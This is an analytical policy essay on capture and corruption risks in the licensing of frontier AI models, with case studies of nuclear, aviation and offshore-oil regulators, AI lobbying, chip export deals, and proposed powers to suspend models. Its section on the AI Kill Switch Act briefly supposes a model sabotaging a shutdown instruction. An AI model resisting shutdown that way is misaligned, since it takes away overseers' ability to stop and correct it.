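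Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public still gains from the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator. Capture can create barriers, but it can also weaken rules, which they call "corrosive" capture. Stigler worried about agencies that kept competitors out, whereas most recent complaints are about agencies that let companies do as they please.

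The third condition is hard to meet because companies seldom write down their intentions. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases because they think false accusations of capture are currently more common than missed cases.

### How it happens

A regulator that can't test a product has to rely on what its maker reports, and the maker can mislead it without lying. If a developer runs 20 tests for dangerous skills and shares only the 15 reassuring results, the regulator will think the product is safer than the full results suggest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this gap in knowledge, rapid change, and the concentration of resources in a few companies as reasons AI regulation is especially prone to capture.

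Capture can also happen through staff who move between the regulator and the industry. An official who hopes for a job at a company may avoid annoying it. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and joined a regulated company just over a year later. They call capture plausible in that case but unproven. But companies also hire strict regulators, because they know the rules best. And an agency that refused to hire from the industry might have nobody who understood the product.

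Companies can also gain from rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford far more easily than small ones to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do more good than harm. In AI, the burden may spread to smaller companies without anyone changing the rule. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models in a few years, including those of companies that can't easily afford to comply.

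Officials who work closely with an industry's executives may come to see every problem as the executives do. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if companies set out to change officials' minds for private gain and the public lost as a result. That test makes sense for assigning blame, but a regulator should also guard against mistaken beliefs that officials pick up by accident, because they can do just as much damage.

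A legislature can cause capture by telling one agency both to promote an industry and to police it. Every danger the agency's inspectors find then makes the industry harder to promote.

### Three regulators

The United States Atomic Energy Commission had such a mandate. A 1954 law required it both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. In the mid-1960s its experts updated a study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that one might kill 45,000 people, up from 3,400 in the original 1957 study. The commission did not release the update until 1973. By then, small-scale tests had cast doubt on whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core, and at public hearings some of the commission's own experts had criticised its cooling standards as too weak.

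Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and development to another agency.

The commission had plainly neglected one of its two statutory duties, but how much the industry contributed to this is less clear. Congress had told the officials to promote nuclear power, so they would have wanted good news about reactors even if no company had lobbied them.

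Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011 is a clearer case. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economics ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that since 2006 both the agency and the plant's owner, Tepco, had known that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power. The agency also knew that Tepco had not prepared for this, but did not require it to.

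The commission also found that Tepco had used its close relationship with regulators to weaken the rules. In the early 1990s, a government safety panel considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure, and asked the electricity companies to help draft an explanation of why plants didn't need to. This case meets all three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions. In September 2012, Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economics ministry, and reactors had to meet stricter standards before restarting.

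In the third case, the regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do so on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

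In 2020 the majority staff of the House transport committee reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software. In 2016 Boeing had surveyed its employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, and 39% of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

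The overruled experts are evidence of capture. The withheld information is weaker evidence, because deceiving a regulator about one aircraft isn't the same as steadily controlling the regulator. But delegation made the deception easier, because Boeing employed the people best placed to notice the problem. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees and banned companies from interfering with them. Congress did not end delegation, because the FAA still lacked the engineers to do the work itself.

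From the start, an AI regulator could separate promoting the industry from policing it, as Congress and Japan eventually did. Avoiding the FAA's reliance on industry experts would be harder, because most of the experts an AI regulator needs already work for the developers.

### Presidents and movements

An elected president who tells a regulator to be stricter or more lenient has not captured it, because the president is part of the government and voters can remove a president whose policy they dislike. Carpenter and Moss likewise think that deregulation through elections is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency begins on its own. If the president orders the agency to do something its statute forbids, the agency overreaches by obeying.

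A company can capture an agency through the president. Suppose a developer repeatedly persuades the White House to have the regulator approve its models without the usual tests. The orders come from an elected politician, but voters never chose to exempt one developer, and the agency now serves that developer's interest. Secrecy makes this easier, because voters can't punish a policy they don't know about.

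The same test applies to people who fear AI. Carpenter and Moss say that activists can also capture a regulator, for instance if they care more about safety than the public does and shift policy toward their own preferences. The AI safety movement has the means to attempt this. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival, was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices.

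The movement would have captured the regulator if, under its influence, officials kept refusing models that met the standard Congress had set for a license. Paying for advisers is not capture, and neither is persuading officials that AI is dangerous. If the movement convinces Congress to set a low threshold for refusing models, it has won a political argument. Its members would probably say they were serving the public, and might sincerely believe it, but many of the engineers who promoted nuclear power believed that too.

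### The evidence on AI

The most careful study of AI companies' influence, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is now almost three years old. In January and February 2024, the researchers interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table lists the channels of influence that the experts most often named as important.

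| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Choosing what information to release | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Their main fear was that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said developers weren't trying to protect a market because their products were not yet a commercial success, a reason that is now out of date. The other said a billion-dollar training run was already a bigger obstacle than any rule. The interviews recorded what experts believed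 before any American law on frontier models existed, so they can't show whether the companies' influence worked.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles from around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. One of the two most common types was the spread of narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, many of these cases are attempts at influence, not capture. A company that says regulation stifles innovation may be right, and even if it is wrong, officials may ignore it.

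Spending on AI lobbying has grown quickly. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. That total is uncertain, since Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) totals the companies' own filings at $5.79 million and attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

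In the November elections, Public First, a group that supports stricter rules and has money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). These figures contradict the head of a campaign group, quoted by POGO, who says that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. Leading the Future's backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also gave outside the group. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts total contributions at $116 million from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and $50 million from Brockman and his wife, mostly for Republicans.

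It is unclear what the spending achieved. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of the 41 were running in safe seats. Leading the Future helped to defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's frontier AI law, in a primary in which Public First spent almost twice as much. It also spent over $2 million supporting the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. However, as NDTV Profit notes, blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one, so a group that wants no law needs fewer supporters in Congress.

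People have also moved between government and the companies. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In the United States, Ball was the main drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, moved to a think tank, and in June 2026 announced that he would lead a new frontier AI policy team at OpenAI. Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that the team is separate from the company's lobbyists and that Ball will remain free to publish independent views. Ball had opposed central licensing long before joining OpenAI, so the job can't explain that opinion. But a company the government may soon regulate has hired someone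 who knows how the White House makes AI policy.

The government's testers depend on developers for access to models, because review under the June order is voluntary. A tester who publishes harsh findings might not get the next model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, also has a mild form of the Atomic Energy Commission's problem. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed and reorganised the centre and told it both to test models for security risks and to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation.

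Officials who rely on one company for evidence about another may end up too harsh rather than too lenient. The report that led the government to restrict Fable 5 reportedly came from Amazon, which also sells AI services.

### The charge against Anthropic

Critics say Anthropic wants a licensing regime because it would profit from one. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argues that the company has stoked fears about AI more aggressively than its main rivals. On this view, the June order hurt Anthropic briefly but made the whole industry want a predictable legal process, which could lead to the approval regime Anthropic had asked for. When Amodei called for a government power to block releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted more accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening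 scenarios as marketing.

Stigler's theory makes the charge plausible. Anthropic already tests its models for the four dangers on its list, so a law requiring such tests would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had to build a testing team. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described this strategy in general terms, saying that a large company may ask the government to require what it already does, which costs the company little and forces competitors to match it. Anthropic has also spent money on its cause, giving $20 million to Public First Action, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Ball, who now works at a rival, cites safeguards that degraded Fable's output as an example of an anti-competitive move presented as safety.

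Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company's framework exempts smaller developers, so most of the cost would fall on companies such as Google and OpenAI, which can easily afford it. A newcomer could grow very large before the law applied to it, so the law would do little to keep new competitors out. A power to block dangerous models would also threaten whichever company had the most capable one, which in 2026 was often Anthropic.

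The exemption doesn't rule out capture, because Stigler found that industries often have to give small firms favours to get what they want. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. A large developer might accept an exemption for small companies in exchange for a rule that restrained its serious rivals.

A useful test for capture is whether any provision would help Anthropic without making anyone safer. A gain for Anthropic is not enough to show capture, because the large food companies also gained from a good rule about refrigerated lorries. A strict test before release would be harder on companies that publish their weights, which Anthropic does not do, but there is a good safety reason for this because published weights cannot be withdrawn once they are out. The framework's failure to give the agency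 a clear power over internal use is more suspicious, since Anthropic relies on its own models for research. Even so, such a power would be difficult to design, so there may be an innocent reason for the omission.

### Applying the test to AI policy

Preventing catastrophic harm is the most widely accepted statement of the public interest in AI policy. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, but preventing harm came up as a goal in 15 of the 17 interviews. A critic could reasonably add that the rules should be no more burdensome than necessary.

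The accusation that Anthropic has captured policy to shut out its rivals fails the second condition. Congress has not passed a licensing law, so there has been no policy shift for Anthropic to cause. The evidence shows, at most, an attempt at capture.

Corrosive capture is a stronger possibility. CSIS found that the state laws that passed mostly mirror what companies already did, while the most demanding bills failed. At the federal level, the June order planned for government officials to test models, but the September accord relies on companies' own controls and on auditors they hire. The companies lobbied heavily in between. Infobae reports that in that quarter OpenAI was in contact with the White House and the Commerce Department, among others, about cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and frameworks for safety oversight.

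None of this shows that the lobbying caused the change. President Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, and he may have believed that without any lobbying. The June order is still in force, so the accord may add to existing oversight rather than replace it. A demanding state bill can also fail because legislators honestly think it is a bad bill.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the government: early drafts of the accord and of the August framework, the companies' comments on them, and the advice of the officials who test models. If these documents showed that the officials wanted a stricter pass mark and that the White House lowered it after developers objected, without any safety reason, that would be good evidence of capture. The White House has not published even the final version of the framework, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

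## Corruption: when the power to license is used for private gain

Corruption is the use of a public office for ends its mandate does not allow, typically private or partisan gain. Unlike capture, it can consist of a single decision, even one within the regulator's scope. Suppose an official takes $1 million to approve a model that has honestly passed every test. The statute allows the approval, which may well be right, but the official acted corruptly by selling it.

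### Three accounts of corruption

The narrowest account of corruption covers bribery and self-dealing. In bribery, someone gives an official a benefit in exchange for a decision. Self-dealing doesn't require a second person. For example, an official who owns shares in a developer can profit by approving its model. American courts read bribery law narrowly. Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia, took about $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman and arranged meetings for him. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 2016 because arranging a meeting is not by itself an "official act". Granting a licence plainly is an official act, but phoning a tester to ask about a friend's application might not be.

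The political theorist Dennis Thompson and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig think an institution can be corrupt even if nobody in it takes a bribe. In Thompson's best-known example, five senators met in 1987 with federal regulators who were investigating a savings bank owned by Charles Keating. Keating had given about $1.3 million to the senators' campaigns and causes. Thompson argued that the senators' conduct was corrupt because they did a service for a donor in a way that bypassed the proper process, even though the benefit to them was political and senators often ask agencies about constituents' problems. Thompson's review *Theories of Institutional Corruption* explains that this view shifts reformers' attention from removing bad individuals to changing the rules and incentives that affect everyone.

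In *Institutional Corruption Defined*, Lessig compares a corrupted institution to a compass with a magnet near it. The magnet represents a systematic influence, which may be legal, that diverts the institution from its purpose or weakens public trust in it. In the Lessig Wiki's *Institutional Corruption*, a contributor named Marks suggests that Lessig's definition works well when nobody seriously disputes an institution's purpose, and that Thompson's may work better when people do. Lessig's would therefore suit a safety regulator with a short list of dangers.

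In *Political Corruption*, Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti define corruption as using the power of an office to pursue an agenda that the official could not justify to colleagues by the terms of the office's mandate. An official who refuses to license a critic's model out of party loyalty is therefore corrupt, even without gaining anything. But by this definition, the official who openly refused the bookkeeping model to save jobs may be corrupt too, though most people would call that refusal overreach. Critics also object that the definition gives too little weight to selfish motives.

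### Why licensing is exposed

Licensing decisions about frontier models are worth a lot of money to developers. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $100 million a week. An official who asks for four more weeks of tests would cost the developer $400 million, so a $1 million favour to avoid the delay would be cheap. The official can impose this cost without refusing the licence, and asking for another test always sounds prudent.

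Frontier licensing also involves very few decisions. An examiner who sells driving licences will soon have a much higher pass rate than other examiners, and an auditor can notice. A frontier regulator might make ten decisions a year, about models that differ in many ways, so statistics would not reveal that it had sold one. Ten decisions are also few enough for a president to handle personally. But journalists and rival companies can study ten decisions much more closely than ten thousand, if officials publish their reasons.

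If officials keep the reasons for their decisions secret, even a favour to a political party could go unnoticed. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, describes two hypothetical cases. In one, officials name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, and leave out the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president holds back one company's model while clearing the model of a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

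### The Minerals Management Service

An older American regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, faced such temptations. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and policed safety on the rigs. One of its programmes received some of that share as oil and gas instead of cash, and its staff then sold the fuel.

In September 2008 the department's inspector general reported that about a third of that programme's staff had accepted gifts or hospitality from oil and gas companies. Two employees had together done so at least 135 times. Most of the gifts were small, and some staff said they had to mix with the industry to understand the market. In a separate case of self-dealing, an official helped write the terms of a consulting contract, retired, and then won the contract. The gifts broke ethics rules, but it would be hard to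 show that any one of them had led to a particular decision.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The employees in the 2008 scandal sold oil and gas and did not inspect rigs, although people often connect that scandal with the spill. In a more relevant report from May 2010, the inspector general found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals and sports tickets from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. The inspector general did not connect the gifts with the explosion in that report.

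The presidential commission on the spill was more concerned about the government's own income from offshore drilling, which came to billions of dollars a year. It found that the agency, which was also short of trained staff, had put revenue before safety. This fits Lessig's account, since the money diverted the agency from its safety work without enriching any official.

Within a month of the explosion, the interior secretary ordered the agency split into three bodies, to lease the seabed, enforce safety and collect the money. The reorganisation was complete by October 2011. Safety officials no longer worked for an agency that depended on drilling revenue, but an inspector who hoped for a job with an oil company still faced the same temptation.

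### A share of the revenue from chip sales

The American government now earns money from AI chip sales that it has the power to forbid. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed that decision in July, shortly after Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*, Trump asked in August for 20% of the sales in exchange for the licences, and Huang offered 15%. White House technology staff had not vetted the idea.

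At first no rule required the payment. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief said the company already had licences and would not pay until it saw "a true regulatory document" (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia Can't Pay US 15% Unless Trump's Plan Formalised, Says CFO*).

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, this time for 25% of the sales. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang told a House inquiry on 1 December 2026 that Trump began at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25%.

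The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials collect the 25% when the chips enter the United States. Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* explains that the government charges it as an import tax when the chips come from Taiwan for a security review before going on to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls this a workaround. In The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, he says Nvidia's top lawyer had warned that the company could not lawfully just hand over its profits.

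The administration defends H200 sales to China as a policy compromise between selling the country the best American chips and selling it none. Officials think selling none would help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule requires outside testing, caps sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States and bans military use, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2026).

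The department has since approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s. The House committee says the buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. At a reported price of about $27,000 each, the government's 25% would come to about $3.9 billion. However, Nvidia has shipped only a fraction of the chips because of Chinese restrictions.

The revenue share fits Ceva and Ferretti's account much better than it fits bribery or self-dealing, which don't apply because the money goes to the Treasury. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and the 2018 export control statute forbids officials from charging a fee to consider a licence application. Officials can use the statute's aims to defend the sales but not the payment, because a chip that would help the Chinese army will do so whether or not Nvidia has paid. For the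 same reason, the payment would fail the courts' test for permit conditions.

Lessig's account fits only if the money makes officials more willing to approve sales. The H20 case is weak evidence of that, because the administration decided to allow the sales before Trump asked for a share. In the H200 case, the administration allowed the sales and set its share at the same time.

Nvidia also donated towards a new ballroom, and Huang testified that the White House had asked the company for $25 million. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026) dates the pledge to October 2025, two months before the H200 announcement, and reports that Nvidia asked to remain anonymous. Nvidia says the gift was independent of its business interests, and Huang told the House that it had nothing to do with the H200 decision, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not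 recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026).

Nobody has produced public evidence of an exchange, so a charge of bribery remains unproven. But Thompson's account of corruption doesn't require an exchange. It would be enough if the White House asked a company for a benefit while the company's licences were under review, and the company then got them in a way that bypassed the normal process. Trump's personal bargaining with Huang is some evidence that the process was bypassed.

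### The Emirati investment in the Trump family's company

A more serious allegation involves money paid to officials' families. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company run by members of the Trump family and relatives of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, backed the vehicle and also controls the AI company G42. In November 2025 the administration authorised the sale of 35,000 advanced AI chips to G42.

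In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), five Democratic senators ask whether the investment influenced the administration's decisions. Citing press reports, they say the buyers paid $218 million up front to entities tied to the two families. Witkoff still owned some of the company's cryptocurrency that autumn, according to Fortune (2025).

World Liberty Financial's spokesman says that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the transaction and that claims of a link to chip policy are "100% false". IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the White House also denies any conflict of interest.

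The administration wanted the Gulf states to buy American chips instead of Chinese ones, which is a plausible innocent explanation for the sale to G42. It authorised sales to a Saudi company at the same time, which supports this explanation. But the Saudi sales are weaker evidence because the Trump family has business in Saudi Arabia too. The Trump Organization licenses its name to a Saudi-owned property developer.

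Bribery is again unproven. But if the reports are accurate, Trump and Witkoff had a financial conflict of interest when the administration approved the chips, because the buyer's owner was also their families' business partner. Rules against self-dealing are meant to prevent such conflicts, although the main federal criminal conflict-of-interest law exempts the president. The conflict also fits what Lessig says about public trust, because it gives outsiders good reason to doubt the decision even if officials made it honestly.

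Whether the sale was corrupt is less clear on Ceva and Ferretti's account. If officials can show that it served American security, they have justified it by their mandate, and it may not be corrupt, however much the families earned. This is a good reason not to rely on Ceva and Ferretti's definition alone.

### Government stakes in AI companies

In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Congress had meant as subsidies. In March 2026 a shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued Intel's directors and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (The D&O Diary, *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes*, 2026).

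Board papers from the lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. They record that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). The papers are Intel's own record, and the full meeting notes are still sealed. The directors also gained from the deal, because the government promised to support them in board elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US*.

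The government has no reported stake in a frontier developer, but it has discussed one. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks to give the government a 5% stake, then worth about $42.6 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). The government was still reviewing GPT-5.6 at the time, and the press reported six days later that it had cleared the model.

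*US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) notes that Altman reportedly suggested a government stake to Trump in 2025, long before the review, which makes the timing less suspicious than it looks. Altman argues that the public should share in the profits from AI. Trump has since said that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he has thought about one in Nvidia. He describes such deals as "for the country", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

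None of these deals is bribery on the known facts, since the shares would belong to the public. But a stake would create the influence that worries Lessig. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose more than $4 billion if it refused one of the company's models and the company's value fell by a tenth. It might make money by refusing a competitor's model. The Intel deal may also fit Ceva and Ferretti's account, if officials used grants for building factories to force a sale of shares. Officials could reply that taxpayers deserved a return on their money. Nobody has shown that officials used the review of GPT-5.6 to obtain shares, so the OpenAI talks so far fit none of the three accounts.

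### Telling a corrupt refusal from an honest one

Corrupt approvals are hard to discover because the company that benefits won't complain. A company that has been refused a licence will complain, but it needs more than suspicion to prove corruption. After the June order against Anthropic, critics suspected favouritism, but there wasn't enough evidence in the public record to show whether they were right. Five kinds of evidence would help settle such cases.

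| Evidence | Suggests an honest refusal | Suggests a corrupt refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Testers recorded them before the decision | Officials changed them when challenged |
| Comparable cases | The agency also refused rivals' models with similar scores | A donor's model with the same score got a licence |
| Timing | The review kept to its normal schedule | Officials reopened a finished review after the developer declined to donate |
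| Contacts | Officials logged every meeting | A politician privately phoned the testers |
| Payments | No official or relative stood to gain | A rival had invested in an official's family business |

Timing is weak evidence by itself. If a rival makes four donations a year on random dates, there is a 29% chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given decision. A payment shows that an official had a motive but not that it changed the result. Comparing the decision with those on other models can show that it did, if the models are alike. The most convincing case would combine several kinds of evidence, such as a payment from a rival, a call from a politician to the testers, and then a refusal on grounds that the agency had not applied to anyone else.

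Records of contacts matter most when the people involved remember little. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the House he routinely deleted his messages but could not recall whether he had deleted those with Trump or Lutnick. Deleting messages doesn't prove wrongdoing, and any he deleted might have cleared everyone involved. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

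## Safeguards that keep a licensing power narrow

Evidence of corruption usually emerges long after a decision, too late to help the developer. Legislators can also limit in advance what officials may do. An EU law, two bills in Congress, and three proposals from AI companies or their chief executives show different ways to do this.

### Six designs

Anthropic's June 2026 framework lists four violations that would let an agency act: the developer has not published the required documents, its evaluator was biased or unqualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Under the strictest version, the agency would have to sue to impose any of these penalties. If a catastrophe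 was imminent, it could act first, but its order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic offers these safeguards as options that legislators can mix, so Congress could adopt the blocking power and leave out the requirement to sue. As a likely defendant, Anthropic has an interest in making the agency go to court.

OpenAI's blueprint, from the same month, would not let any official veto a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most capable models and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. In its commentary on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology accepts that this avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public, but objects that it also removes the only way to block a release. The blueprint would let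 the developer go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, whereas the institute would rather give the testers a short extension.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a private standards body in July 2026. According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund the body and the US government would back it, making it similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market, so the private body would in effect issue licences. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much, because comparable international bodies worked only where non-compliance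 carried real penalties.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a power to stop a model rather than to license one. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it whenever a new finding supported renewal. This power was a late addition. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC* that the draft the sponsors released in June gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

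The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the secretary of homeland security a similar power, but only after something had gone wrong outside testing, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or killing at least ten people through unintended conduct. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would operate the switch, and that officials could begin with a mild step such as disabling one capability. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

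The European Union's AI Act already contains a power of this kind. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand information about a general-purpose model and test it. It can tell the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office may first negotiate with the developer and accept binding promises instead. The law defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole". The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

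| Design | Who decides | Grounds | Strongest remedy | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | A court, at an agency's request | Four listed violations | Limits on a model already in use | The same court, on a fast schedule |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after federal tests | The developer's own judgement | None before release | Public disclosure, and liability for severe harm |
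| Hassabis's standards body | A private board, mostly of independent experts | Tests for cyber, biological and deception risks | Exclusion from the US market, once passing is compulsory | Oversight by the US government |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension of development, use or release | A hearing held by the secretary, and a court after a final order |
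| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | An incident that has already happened | Shutdown | A petition to the secretary, and an appeals court |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Breach of a duty, or systemic risk | Withdrawal or recall | The EU's courts |

Only the EU's power is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and the bill's sponsor is now rewriting it. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, has not passed either. If the present Congress does not pass the bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

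### A dangerous capability on a Friday evening

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday an outside researcher shows officials that a model released that week will write working attacks on power-grid software. Nobody has used it for an attack yet. The table compares the FRONTIER Act with the strictest version of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic doesn't specify how long an order could last without a court's approval, so the example assumes seven days.

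| Time | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework, strictest version |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | The secretary may act on a preliminary view of the danger | The agency may not act on its own view, so it asks the independent evaluator to check |
| Friday, 9 p.m. | The secretary consults the under secretary, writes down why there is no time to warn the developer, and suspends the model | The model stays available unless the developer withdraws it |
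| Saturday, noon | The developer repairs its safeguards and asks the secretary to lift the order | The evaluator confirms a significant risk, and the agency suspends the model and sues |
| Monday | Congress receives a copy of the order | A judge starts work on the case |
| The next Saturday | The secretary has another week to answer the developer | The order ends unless the judge has upheld it |
| Day 45 | The order ends unless the secretary has made it final | The judge's ruling applies |

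The FRONTIER Act stops the model 15 hours sooner, which matters more than anything else in the table if someone would have attacked the grid that night. But if the researcher was wrong, a developer earning $100 million a week could lose about $640 million over 45 days, compared with $100 million over seven days.

The developer also has to persuade the official who issued the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, it can demand a hearing within ten days, at which the secretary must disclose the evidence and bear the burden of proof. But the secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chooses, conducts the hearing. The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final one. If a secretary withdrew an order after 18 days, as the Commerce Department did in June, no judge would decide whether it had been justified.

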